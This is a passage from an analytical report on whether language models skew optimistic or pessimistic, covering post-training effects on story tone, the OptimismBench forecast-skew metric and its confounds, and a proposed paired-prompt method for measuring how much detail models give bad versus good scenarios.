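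Post-training seems to have reduced enthusiasm in at least one model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, post-training strengthened the patterns for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakened those for "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". These measurements don't show how the model's stories end, but they make it risky to assume that every developer's post-training leads to more cheerful writing.

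Some of the idealised picture comes from the original training text. In the chatroom study, 27 to 62% of the characters that models invented had professional jobs, such as software engineer or teacher, compared with about 10% of the world's workers. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations make up 40% of the world's workers but never exceeded 6.4% of the characters. Bian and colleagues then counted job titles in a huge collection of books and found a similar imbalance. Professionals accounted for 52% of the mentions and farm and elementary workers for less than 2%, so a model could learn the imbalance from books alone.

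Post-training probably contributes to the pleasant tone, particularly in older assistants, but none of these studies isolates its effect on endings. Researchers would need to give a base model and the assistant trained from it the same story openings, then compare how many of their stories end well. A result for one developer's models might not apply to another's.

### What a happy ending leaves out

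Suppose the river city asks a model for a hopeful scenario about its flood wall and gets this invented passage:

> In the spring of 2040, Mara climbed the new flood wall and smelled wet stone and lime blossom. The old tightness in her chest was gone. There had been hard years and angry meetings, but in the end the neighbours had talked, and listened, and chosen to build together. Below her, children were racing paper boats.

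The passage would score well for positive language, and its plot goes from trouble to safety. It also has plenty of detail, including a date, a named woman, two smells and a physical feeling. Russell and colleagues found that sensory and bodily details are more common in machine-written stories than in human ones. Smells featured in 82% of the machine-written stories and 57% of the human ones, and models usually conveyed emotion through the body, which human authors did much less often.

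The passage is happy and vivid but thin as a scenario, because almost none of its detail would help the city build a wall. Only the words "talked, and listened, and chosen to build together" cover what matters to a planner, and they leave out what the angry residents objected to, what changed their minds, who paid, and what the city gave up to afford it. The same words could describe how a city agreed on a new tram line or a merger of two schools.

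Readers of GPT-4's stories noticed something similar. One told Tian and colleagues in an interview that everything went according to the characters' plans, and that conflicts often ended through "talking it out" or "some 'community effort'". Readers also disliked "miracle turns", in which fortunes improved without adequate reason. These comments are close to the suspicion that models write successes in little detail, but they come from only two follow-up interviews, and nobody asked whether the unhappy endings were better explained.

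Endings that rely on inner acceptance are another problem for planners. A novel can be complete once Mara makes peace with the river, even if the river floods again the following year, but planners need conditions in the city to change.

Many happy endings also fall short of a positive scenario. In "man in a hole", the plot shape GPT-4 used most often, someone who is already doing well gets into trouble and recovers, but may end up no better off than before. A story about a city that floods and fully recovers, for example, doesn't describe a better life than the one people had before the flood. A gradual rise is closer to what a planner needs, but GPT-4 used it for only 13% of its plots.

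Some evidence suggests that models do explain how their stories reach their endings. The judge in Russell and colleagues' study rated how continuous the chain of causes was from the first incident to the ending, on a scale from 1 to 5. Machine-written stories averaged 4.20 and human ones 3.92. The main character's choices also determined the outcome in 69% of machine-written stories and 46% of human ones. A model that can do this in fiction should be able to explain how a flood wall came to be built.

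A continuous chain can still have steps that are too easy. In the same study, 79% of the machine-written stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of the human-written ones. A story with a single plotline has less room for an insurer, a rival district or a contractor whose interests get in the way. It may show clearly what the main character did but leave out the people who could have stopped it.

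A model can prefer happy endings and still write about catastrophes in more detail. It might end nine stories out of ten happily, yet explain the disaster in the tenth more fully than anything in the other nine. The film plots provide little evidence on this, because GPT-4 wrote so few with either of the two unhappy shapes in the table. The summaries that readers classified included at most about a dozen.

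## Testing whether model forecasts lean optimistic or pessimistic

A model's story endings don't show how likely it considers good and bad events, since a writer can end most stories happily and still think that most real projects fail. Researchers have to ask for probabilities instead. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for them and classed 14 as optimistic and two as pessimistic. However, its score measures whether pairs of answers add up to 100, and a hopeful outlook is only one of several reasons why they might not.

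### Signed and unsigned error

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The usual summary score, expected calibration error, groups forecasts with similar probabilities and compares the average forecast in each group with the share of events that happened. It then averages the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their signs, so it can't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

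Suppose a city has 100 projects and half of them finish on time. One model gives every project a 70% chance of finishing on time, and another gives every project 30%. Both have a calibration error of 20 points. They also have the same Brier score, the average squared distance between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the project finished on time, 0 if it didn't), which is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.29. Yet relying on the first model would encourage the city to start too many projects, and relying on the second would encourage it to start too few. Subtracting the actual rate from the forecast distinguishes them, giving a signed error of +20 points for the first model and −20 for the second.

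Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured signed errors for three older models on 568 past questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. On average, GPT-4o overestimated the chance of a "Yes" by 12 percentage points, Claude Sonnet by 7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14. But Spiro sorted the questions by subject, not by whether a "Yes" would be good news (a cure) or bad news (a war), so these figures can't distinguish optimism from a general tendency to answer "Yes".

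Sorting the questions by whether the event is good or bad would help separate optimism from general overestimation. If a model overestimated the probability of good events by 12 percentage points and bad events by 6, its general overestimation would be the average, 9 points, and its optimism would be half the difference, 3 points. This approach needs many questions with known answers, and those answers may have been in the model's training data. Spiro suspected this for 27% of the questions.

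### Two questions about one event

Cho and Koshiyama ask about each event twice, in opposite forms, so they don't need known answers. They wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each about study, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and projects at work. In one, a student has attended most classes but finds some topics less familiar than others. The model estimates the chance, from 0 to 100, that the student passes the exam. In a separate request with the same text, it estimates the chance that the student does not pass.

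The scenarios contain no statistics, and a reasonable estimate could be anywhere from 20 to 80. Each model answered every question five to ten times. Cho and Koshiyama left out answers of exactly 50, which they treated as refusals to commit. Including them changed the results only slightly.

Since the student either passes or doesn't, the two answers should add up to 100. The score for a pair is:

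skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

P(good) is the answer to the good question, and P(bad) is the answer to the bad one. The term in brackets is the chance of success that P(bad) implies. Cho and Koshiyama average the score over all scenarios and read a positive average as optimism and a negative one as pessimism.

For example, a city team must finish designing a flood wall by June. It has done similar work before, but two of its engineers are new. A model gives a 65% chance that the team finishes by June and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it does not. The second answer implies a 50% chance of success, so the skew is 65 − (100 − 50) = +15, and the model counts as optimistic.

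As a check, Cho and Koshiyama added 15 questions that stated the probability, such as a 25% admission rate. The models repeated the stated probability and showed no skew. Gaps appeared only when a model had to estimate the probability.

### Results for the 16 models

Skews ranged from +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to −7.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored +13.1, GPT-5.4 +10.0 and Gemini Pro 3.1 +4.2. Claude Opus 4.6 had the only other negative score, −5.1, while Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

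The choice of model accounted for 35% of the variation in skew, the scenario for 24%, and the subject area for 4%. Models disagreed most about health habits, where GPT-5.4-mini scored +19.9 and Sonnet scored −10.2.

Cho and Koshiyama added one encouraging or one discouraging sentence to scenarios, for instance about a company founder's experience. The estimates for the two versions differed by about 21 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Sonnet, which is more than the skew of any model in the main test. A single remark about a project may therefore affect a planner's forecast more than the choice of model does.

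### Optimism or a habit of agreeing

Skew equals P(good) + P(bad) − 100, so swapping the two answers doesn't change the score. A model that gave the flood-wall team a 50% chance of finishing and a 65% chance of not finishing would also score +15, although it gave failure the higher probability. A model that answered 85 and 15 would score zero because its answers add up to 100, but it would be plainly optimistic if only half of such teams finish on time.

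Cho and Koshiyama open with a model that rates a start-up's chance of success at 70% and of failure at 15%. The formula gives this forecast a skew of −15, which counts as pessimistic, although most readers would call the forecast optimistic.

A positive skew therefore means only that a model gives too much total probability to the outcomes it is asked about. The cause could be optimism (which raises the probability given to the good outcome), pessimism (which raises the probability given to the bad one), or acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a question proposes. Question form does affect models' answers. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that putting questions in a yes/no format changed the answers across tasks and in three languages.

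Cho and Koshiyama believe that their design separates optimism from acquiescence, but they tested for flattery. They changed the person in the scenario from a stranger to the user or the user's friend, and estimates moved by less than 2 points. This doesn't rule out acquiescence, because a model that tends to agree with any statement would do so whoever the statement was about.

The separate averages for good and bad questions are more informative. Cho and Koshiyama give them for six models, from a smaller set of runs. The last column of the table averages P(good) with the chance of success implied by P(bad). For Haiku, this is (49.8 + 43.6) / 2, or about 47. Imel and Qi (2026) adjust similar pairs in the same way in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*.

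| Model | P(good) | P(bad) | Skew | Combined chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

Cho and Koshiyama define a classical optimist as having a P(good) above 50 and a P(bad) below 50. None of the six models meets this definition. Haiku and Gemini Pro 3.1 show the opposite pattern, which counts as pessimism under the same definition, although their positive skews put them among the optimists. Sonnet gives low values to both P(good) and P(bad).

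If a model tends to raise or lower both answers equally, the combined figure cancels out that tendency. The six models' combined figures span only five points. Haiku and Sonnet, which are almost 14 points apart on skew, both score 47, which suggests their forecasts are about equally optimistic. A score of 47 doesn't prove pessimism, because nobody knows the right average for these scenarios.

The habit may affect the two answers differently, because the question about the bad outcome usually contains the word "not". Cho and Koshiyama could check this by adding pairs in which the question about the good outcome contains "not" instead, such as "Will the flood wall fail?" and "Will the flood wall not fail?"

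### Gaps without good or bad news

Answers also fail to add up when neither outcome is good or bad, and optimism can't explain those failures. Imel and Qi tested three small open models on invented situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a red token or a blue one. Each request also included the model's supposed earlier estimate and those of its neighbours in a simulated group. The paired answers often failed to add up to 100%, and in all three models the average gap was larger than the change from a simple rewording.

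The sign of the gap can depend on how researchers read the answer. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not. When the model wrote its probabilities as numbers, the pairs added up to about 105% on average. When Li and colleagues instead used the probability the model assigned to "yes" as its next word, the pairs added up to about 74%. By Cho and Koshiyama's formula, the same model would count as slightly optimistic under the first method and very pessimistic under the second.

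Other researchers don't treat such gaps as a sign of optimism. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) applies the same sum to the numbers models assign to pairs of words such as "likely" and "unlikely", and calls the result a failure to add up. According to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), forecasts are usually inconsistent because forecasting systems ask the model each question separately.

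Seeing its earlier answers may help a model give consistent probabilities. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 for Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's chances of winning a given state in the 2020 American election. The model could see its seven most recent answers, and its pairs added up to almost exactly 100. Pairs from people who had answered the same questions before the election missed 100 by an average of 25 points. But consistent forecasts can still be too optimistic. A campaign aide who gives their own candidate a 90% chance and the opponent 10% is consistent, but may be far too hopeful.

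OptimismBench's control questions state the answer, so they don't show how a model behaves when it is unsure about something neither good nor bad. If researchers added uncertain but neutral pairs and subtracted the gap found there, any remaining gap would be better evidence that valence affects forecasts.

### Before and after post-training

Post-training may contribute to the cheerful tone of models' fiction, and Cho and Koshiyama tested whether it also changes the probabilities that models assign. They compared base models with the assistants made from them. The table gives the skews for Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, the two families with several pairs. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

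| Model | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |

Post-training lowered the skew in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. Cho and Koshiyama describe the Qwen result as a smaller bias, which is true of three models, but in the 1.7B and 4B models the skew moved further from zero. They also tested one Google Gemma model and one Mistral model before and after post-training. The skew rose from −17.5 to +36.0 in Gemma and fell slightly in Mistral, although the Mistral base model gave a usable answer only 11% of the time.

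The direction is consistent within each family, but models in a family share training methods, so the results from five Qwen models are not independent. The two larger Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time.

These shifts may have little to do with optimism. The base version of Llama-3.2-1B scored −33.7, so its two answers added up to only about 66, while the assistant version's added up to about 107. Post-training might have moved the model from giving low numbers to giving slightly high ones. Separate averages for good and bad questions would help settle this, but they were published for only six models, none of which is in this comparison. Cho and Koshiyama suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that Qwen's developers rewarded truthfulness more and Llama's rewarded helpfulness.

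### "Language models" as a class

Cho and Koshiyama also ran the test on 17 models in English, Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. The skew varied more between models than between languages. Its standard deviation was 7.2 points across models in the same language, and 1.5 points across languages for the same model. Sonnet stayed between −7.7 and −9.1 in all six languages, but Mistral Small ranged from +9.6 in English to +20.1 in Chinese. Language may matter more in other tasks, as it did when Touchent changed the language in which models reasoned about a nuclear launch.

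The claim that "language models are optimistic" is therefore too broad, even if skew did measure optimism. It would be wrong for Sonnet and Opus, and a result for an assistant might not hold for its base model. The test also covers models their developers have since replaced, and nobody seems to have published scores for the newest ones.

The score also depends on the task. In a small trial with seven models, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model how strongly it would recommend acting or not acting, and how significant the opportunities and risks were. With the same formula, Llama 3.3 70B scored −69.6 for recommendations and +36.6 for significance, compared with +13.1 for probabilities. These scores are even harder to interpret, because a project can have both large opportunities and large risks, and the two ratings need not add up to 100.

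Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found a clearer effect of valence, but in ratings of feelings rather than in forecasts. They asked models how winning or losing a sum of money would feel. Eight of nine assistants rated gains more strongly than equal losses, and so did a base model, which suggests that post-training isn't the only source of the difference. The difference mostly disappeared when models made choices about the same sums. Two models were also tested by having them rate all the outcomes together, and the difference then vanished or reversed.

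Claude's live financial advice was mostly optimistic, the opposite of what one would expect if its negative skews reflected a general pessimism. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily Buy and Sell calls on 24 large American-listed stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were Buy at least 95% of the time, even after the market had fallen. Sell made up only 1.8% of Claude's calls, compared with 8.5% of Gemini's and 27.5% of DeepSeek's. The study left out advice to hold a stock, so these figures may understate how cautious the models' advice was.

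Models with different skews can still make correlated errors. Spiro found that the errors of the three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly, so a planning office that consulted all three would often get the same mistake from each.

### Fair probabilities and lopsided stories

A model can pass every test of this kind and still describe bad outcomes in more detail than good ones. Suppose half of all comparable flood walls finish on time, and a model gives the city's wall a 50% chance of finishing on time and a 50% chance of being late. Its probabilities are accurate and add up to 100%, but it could still write three pages about the delay and one sentence about the success. So correcting a model's probabilities might not make its scenarios more evenly detailed.

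OptimismBench does collect a little prose, because each model has to give a reason for its estimate. For the student's exam, GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. It explained each estimate in one sentence that mentioned the good attendance and the unfamiliar topics, and the two sentences were about the same length. But the instructions allowed no more than two sentences, so neither outcome could get much more detail than the other.

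## How to measure a gap in detail between bad and good scenarios

A planning office could check whether a model writes bad scenarios in more detail than good ones by requesting matched pairs and counting what each scenario explains. The test below is a proposal, and most of its parts come from research on other problems, such as bias in the news and the errors of models that grade text.

### Unequal elaboration

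The closest published definition of detail skew concerns news articles. Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT*, had two trained annotators read 50 English articles and mark passages likely to trigger any of nine cognitive biases in a reader. One, negativity bias, applies when an article emphasises or elaborates bad news more than good or neutral news "of comparable magnitude". Reporting bad news doesn't count as negativity bias by itself. In their example, a writer calls the loss of 200,000 jobs a "catastrophic collapse" and then mentions a "modest" 30,000 new ones. A fair version gives both numbers and the net loss of 170,000.

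A ten-step explanation of a flood is evidence of skew only by comparison, for example if the model explains an equally large improvement, requested in the same way, in four steps. The BAIT definition covers only excess attention to bad news, so a test of scenarios also has to record gaps in the other direction, as a signed forecasting error does.

### Paired prompts

The two prompts in a pair should differ only in whether the outcome is good or bad. For the river city, one might read, "In 600 words, explain how this city gets from today to a 2040 in which most residents live markedly better." The other would say "worse" instead of "better". A third, neutral prompt would say "differently", to show which kind of outcome the model chooses and how much detail it gives when the user specifies neither good nor bad.

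A "markedly worse" life may still suggest a bigger change than a "markedly better" one. To prevent this, the office could specify that life expectancy rises or falls by three years and typical incomes rise or fall by a fifth. Even then, one story may be easier to explain than the other, which is one reason to give human writers the same prompts.

Cho and Koshiyama followed useful rules when they wrote their paired forecasting questions. They left out named institutions and local customs, changed as few words as possible between the two forms, and made sure that neither form sounded awkward or leading. They also reviewed the wording of any pair whose answers missed a total of 100 by more than 20 points on average. A test of detail shouldn't copy that step, because reviewers who go back only to pairs with large gaps could edit away the effect they are trying to measure. Independent readers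 should instead check every pair before it is used to test any model.

The prompts fix the length because a longer text has more room for detail. But a fixed length can also hide a gap, because a model that would otherwise write 900 words about a disaster and 400 about a success has to shorten the first and pad the second. The office should therefore run a second batch without a set length and report those results separately.

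The test needs many subjects, such as schools, bridges, vaccination and life with advanced AI. One city isn't enough, since a model may have more information about floods than about flood walls. With 100 subjects, three prompts for each and 20 samples of each prompt, every model would write 6,000 scenarios, each in a new conversation. The models should come from several developers.

The human writers should work without AI and to the same length. Each could write one good and one bad scenario on different subjects, in random order, so that ideas don't carry over. Their writing serves as a comparison rather than an ideal, since the Budapest students also found bad futures easier to imagine.

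### What to count

The main measure is the number of concrete causal steps between the present and the outcome. A step is a pair of events where the text presents the first as causing the second. For example, a scenario has three steps if it says that a pump failure causes the river to flood two districts, the flood drives insurers away, and their departure leaves the council unable to borrow. "Investment and cooperation transformed the city" has no steps because it describes no particular event.

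Raters need strict rules for identifying causes and effects. The annotators in *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (2026) marked the smallest phrase that expressed a cause and its effect, treated ambiguous cases as non-causal, and ignored hypothetical claims. Raters of scenarios can't ignore all hypothetical claims, since the whole story is hypothetical, but they can ignore anything the story presents as only a possibility.

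The weakness of this measure is that writers can divide the same events into more or fewer steps. The pump story would gain steps if it described the water rising, reaching the top of the wall and spilling over, but a planner would learn almost nothing more. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) asked nine models to fill in the steps between causes and effects taken from online arguments about climate change. In one of its two data sets, the average chain ranged from about four links for o1-mini to almost eight for Phi-4-mini, and Phi-4-mini's longest chain in the other set had 523. Raw counts are therefore a poor guide to which model explains more. Comparing each model's bad scenarios with its own good ones removes much of this problem, if the model divides events equally finely in both.

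Allein and colleagues also found that most of the models wrote shorter chains when they gave more chains for the same cause and effect. A scenario with three short chains may explain as much as one with a single long chain, so raters should record both the total number of steps and the length of the longest chain.

Another measure is the number of named actors with motives. An actor can be a person, a company or a public body, but it should count only if its action affects a later step and the text gives a reason for that action. This would exclude Mara, who climbs the finished flood wall and smells the lime blossom. Abdelwahed and colleagues use a similar rule in their scenario software, where an action makes sense if it brings the actor closer to a goal, responds to something another actor did to it, or sets up a later action that does either. The weakness of this measure is that a model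 can easily attach a name and a stock motive, such as greed, to every event.

Dates and quantities are the easiest details to count, and software can do most of the counting. But they are also the easiest to invent. "By 2036, 43% of residents had joined" looks precise but doesn't explain how that happened. Raters could count only the figures that matter to a step in the scenario, such as the cost of a wall or the date of the vote that approved it.

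An obstacle is anything that could have prevented the outcome, such as a district that refuses to pay in a good scenario or a safeguard like a backup generator in a bad one. Raters would give one point if the text names the obstacle and a second if it explains how people overcame it or why it failed. "The neighbours talked and listened" would not earn the second point, but "the council exempted households on low incomes, which won over two opponents" would. This measure requires the most judgement, so raters will probably disagree about it more than about dates.

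Variety has to be measured across samples, because no single scenario can show it. Raters could sort the 20 good scenarios for a city by the event that contributes most to the outcome, do the same for the 20 bad ones, and compare the number of groups. Twenty successes that all begin with a visionary mayor would form one group. Less variety among good scenarios wouldn't prove that they lack detail, since good outcomes may resemble one another more, as Alves argues. A higher temperature could also increase variety without making any single scenario better.

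Length and positive language are poor measures of detail by themselves. A writer can fill 600 words with scenery. Emotional tone scores will differ in almost every pair because the model was prompted to write one good scenario and one bad one, but they are useful for checking that it did so.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the test produces these average numbers of concrete causal steps per scenario.

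| Writers | Bad scenarios | Good scenarios | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 6.0 | 3.6 | 1.67 |
| People | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.43 |

Models and people both explain bad futures more fully than good ones. The ratio is 1.67 for models and 1.43 for people, so the models' ratio is about 17% larger (1.67 / 1.43 ≈ 1.17). The 1.67 is useful for planners who want to know how lopsided a set of drafts will be, and the 1.17 for anyone who wants to know whether using a model makes the problem worse.

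The averages matter as well as the ratio between them. In good scenarios, the models gave slightly more steps than people did, 3.6 compared with 3.5. The models' ratio was larger only because their bad scenarios had more steps than people's, so it would be wrong to report that models write good scenarios in less detail than people do.

Ratios and differences can also lead to different conclusions. If the models had averaged 8.0 and 5.6, their ratio would be 1.43, the same as for people, but their gap would be 2.4 steps, compared with 1.5 for people. The office should decide before the test which figure to use, and should also choose one main measure. With five measures and four models there are 20 comparisons, and if no gap existed in any of them, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

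The 1.17 needs a confidence interval, a range that accounts for chance variation. The analyst can get one with the bootstrap, which means drawing 100 subjects at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, recalculating the final figure, and doing this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Each draw should keep all the stories about a subject together, because 20 stories about the same flood wall are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. The analyst should also redraw the human writers, because some will be more thorough than others.

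If the logarithm of the excess varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval with 25 subjects would run from about 0.96 to 1.42. That includes 1, so the models might be no more lopsided than people. With 100 subjects, the interval would run from about 1.06 to 1.29, which would be reasonable evidence that the gap is larger in models than in people. Generating more stories about the same 25 subjects would help much less than adding subjects.

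### Hiding the outcome from raters

A rater who knows that a story ends in disaster may find it more gripping and credit it with detail it lacks. Researchers can't hide the outcome completely, because some events, such as a pump failing, are obviously bad. But they can remove the ending and the emotional adjectives, and show raters one pair of events at a time, mixing pairs from good and bad scenarios. Raters would then decide only whether the text says that one event led to the other. Afterwards, they could guess which kind of scenario each pair came from, and if they are nearly always right, the attempt to hide the outcome has failed.

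Raters also seem to agree more when they judge small pieces of text. In *A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives* (2026), two annotators judged causal links between given pairs of events in texts about immigration and gun control. Their agreement averaged 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fettach and De Bie's annotators, who judged whole articles for negativity bias, reached 0.47 on a similar scale. One marked bias in 24 articles and the other in 11, so they mainly differed in how much imbalance they tolerated. The same rater should therefore score both scenarios in a pair, so that a strict rater is strict about both.

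### Errors of model judges

People can't read thousands of scenarios, so the office will probably want a model judge, a language model that rates text in place of a human. Such judges can give scores that are too high, as the study of workplace risks suggested. The comparison might still be valid if the scores were equally inflated for good and bad scenarios, so the greater danger is a judge that applies a different standard to each.

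The BAIT results suggest that a model judge could respond to gloomy words and so find extra detail in every bad scenario. Fettach and De Bie gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, ten annotated articles as examples. The models then found negativity bias in an average of 39 of the 50 articles, compared with 23 in the final human labels. Of the passages that the models marked for negativity bias and no annotator had marked for anything, 59% contained a negative word, compared with 20% of random passages of the same length. In one article, all six models marked a plain report of a death toll. Better instructions might help, because the models had only one-line definitions of each bias while the annotators had a full codebook.

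*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists this kind of error as sentiment bias, meaning that emotional tone changes the verdict. The office can test for it with a method from *Judging the Judges* (2026), in which judges compare pairs that should tie. In one version, the council raises a levy, the levy pays for new pumps, and the pumps keep the east side dry. In the other, the council cuts the levy, the cut leaves the pumps unrepaired, and the east side floods. Both versions have two steps, so a judge that regularly counts more steps in the flood version is biased.

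Model judges also favour long answers. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with the text's actual length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. According to *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when people considered two answers equal and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. The judges also favoured whichever answer came first. Using a fixed length deals with most of the length bias, and showing each pair in both orders deals with the order bias.

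Models may also prefer their own writing when judging. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews the evidence for this and examines how labels naming the author affect verdicts. The office should remove such labels and never use a model to judge its own scenarios. A panel of different models helps less than it might seem to, because averaging their verdicts doesn't remove a bias they all share.

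Statistics can correct some of the remaining error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction that relies on a sample labelled by people. Suppose a judge decides whether each candidate step in a scenario is concrete. Its sensitivity is the share of truly concrete steps it accepts, and its specificity is the share of vague ones it rejects. The corrected share of concrete steps is:

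(share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge's errors make a real gap look smaller even when its error rates are the same for both kinds of scenario. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 might accept as concrete 66% of the steps in bad scenarios and 48% in good ones. The corrected shares are (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 60% and (0.48 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 30%. The share of concrete steps is therefore twice as high in the bad scenarios, although the ratio of the raw figures is less than 1.4.

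If the judge's error rates differ between good and bad scenarios, they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose 40% of the steps are concrete in both kinds of scenario, but the judge's specificity drops to 0.5 for bad ones. It would then accept 66% of the steps in bad scenarios and 54% in good ones. The office must therefore estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each kind. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human-labelled items were enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. With the rates in the first example here, the office would need several hundred for each kind of scenario. The method also treats the human labels as correct, which is a strong assumption when people can disagree about what counts as an obstacle.

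### Five scenarios with two endings each

Before paying for new human scenarios, the office could test its counting rules on existing ones. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contains five scenarios that each split into two endings. Each pair of endings follows the same opening, so both involve the same companies, governments and earlier events. A model could write its own two endings from the same opening for comparison.

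The first pair looks like an example of detail skew. In "A bright winter", AI progress slows and people gradually make good use of the tools they have. It is under 400 words long and covers one dated period. In "Decentralised mayhem", hackers misuse a freely available model. It is about twice as long and covers five dated periods. A group breaks the model's safeguards in December 2027, uncensored copies spread, ransomware hits retailers and local governments, and the major powers restrict the publication of large models. The happier ending mostly lists pleasant conditions, such as low prices and time to adapt. Part of its good news is that an AI-designed bioweapon disaster never happens, so it is barely a positive scenario.

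The other pairs don't follow this pattern exactly. "The agent economy" and "Silicon blackmail" have two dated periods each and are closer in length. "The agent economy", the more hopeful of the two, explains how an American ban on releasing powerful models leads Europe to support open ones, which later give dissatisfied users an alternative. "Licensed utopia" has a treaty, a 25% tax on AI and an attempted theft in which spies blackmail two researchers. But its hardest political step gets one sentence, in which a "year-long international debate" ends with the United States, China and the European Union signing. This ending would score highly on a count of dates and figures, but the obstacle score would show the gap.

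CFG's set of scenarios is too small to give a useful interval, and not every pair of endings contrasts a good one with a bad one. For example, the arms-race scenario ends in either open conflict or a long division of the world into rival powers. CFG also revised the scenarios over several months with advice from about 20 experts, so they aren't comparable with a 600-word scenario that a planner writes in an afternoon. Newer models may also have seen CFG's scenarios in training.

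CFG's selection of scenarios also favoured bad outcomes. The team began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can automate AI research, which give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. It removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. It deliberately left out the possibility that powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That choice is sensible for a policy exercise, but a language model that included such a future would look too optimistic compared with this set, even if including it was reasonable.

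### Listing every reachable outcome

Polyscene, the program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, uses a search instead of selecting scenarios. An analyst describes the starting situation and lists the events that can happen, what each one requires and what it changes. The analyst also states the actors' goals, what the organisation cares about, what it expects, and which uncertainties distinguish one outcome from another, then sets the maximum number of events in a story. The program searches all the permitted sequences of events and returns one story for each outcome it can reach.

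The simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise has two uncertainties, whether the oil cartel stays united and whether war breaks out, which give four possible outcomes. The program excludes a united cartel without war, because the company already expects that outcome. When limited to three events, the program finds two of the other three outcomes. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows. A war with a divided cartel takes four events, so the program finds it only when the limit is higher.

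The smallest budget at which an outcome appears is the smallest number of events needed to explain it under the analyst's rules. The paired test could compare the number of events a model gives for each outcome with this minimum. If a good outcome needs six events and a bad one needs three, a model that gives three for each has explained the bad outcome fully but the good one only halfway. Comparing only the model's two counts would not show this difference.

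However, the search covers only the events on the list, and the list can be skewed. For a study of shipping routes, Abdelwahed and colleagues included six events that happen without anyone choosing them: an accidental blockage, an attack on ships, a drought, a surge in demand, a late delivery and a closure by force. They took these from writing about supply-chain risk and Iran's ability to close the Strait of Hormuz. None of them would help the manufacturer whose supplies are at risk. A list drawn from writing about new trade routes would produce different stories.

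The choice of uncertainties can have the same effect. In their study of conflict between six countries, the only uncertainty is which of the 15 pairs are at war, so a peace settlement and a frozen stalemate count as the same outcome. The program excludes the expected outcome, which is no war, so all eight scenarios contain at least one war. That follows from the question the analysts asked and isn't evidence that war is likely. Compared with this set, any model that wrote a peaceful scenario would seem too hopeful.

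The limit of five events may also favour disasters. In the conflict study, two hostile countries can be at war after two events, if one masses its forces and then strikes. A lasting improvement may need talks, a vote, money and years of construction, so the limit could rule it out. But the limit can also exclude bad outcomes, as it did in the shipping study with the factory stoppages that followed the Red Sea attacks in January 2024.

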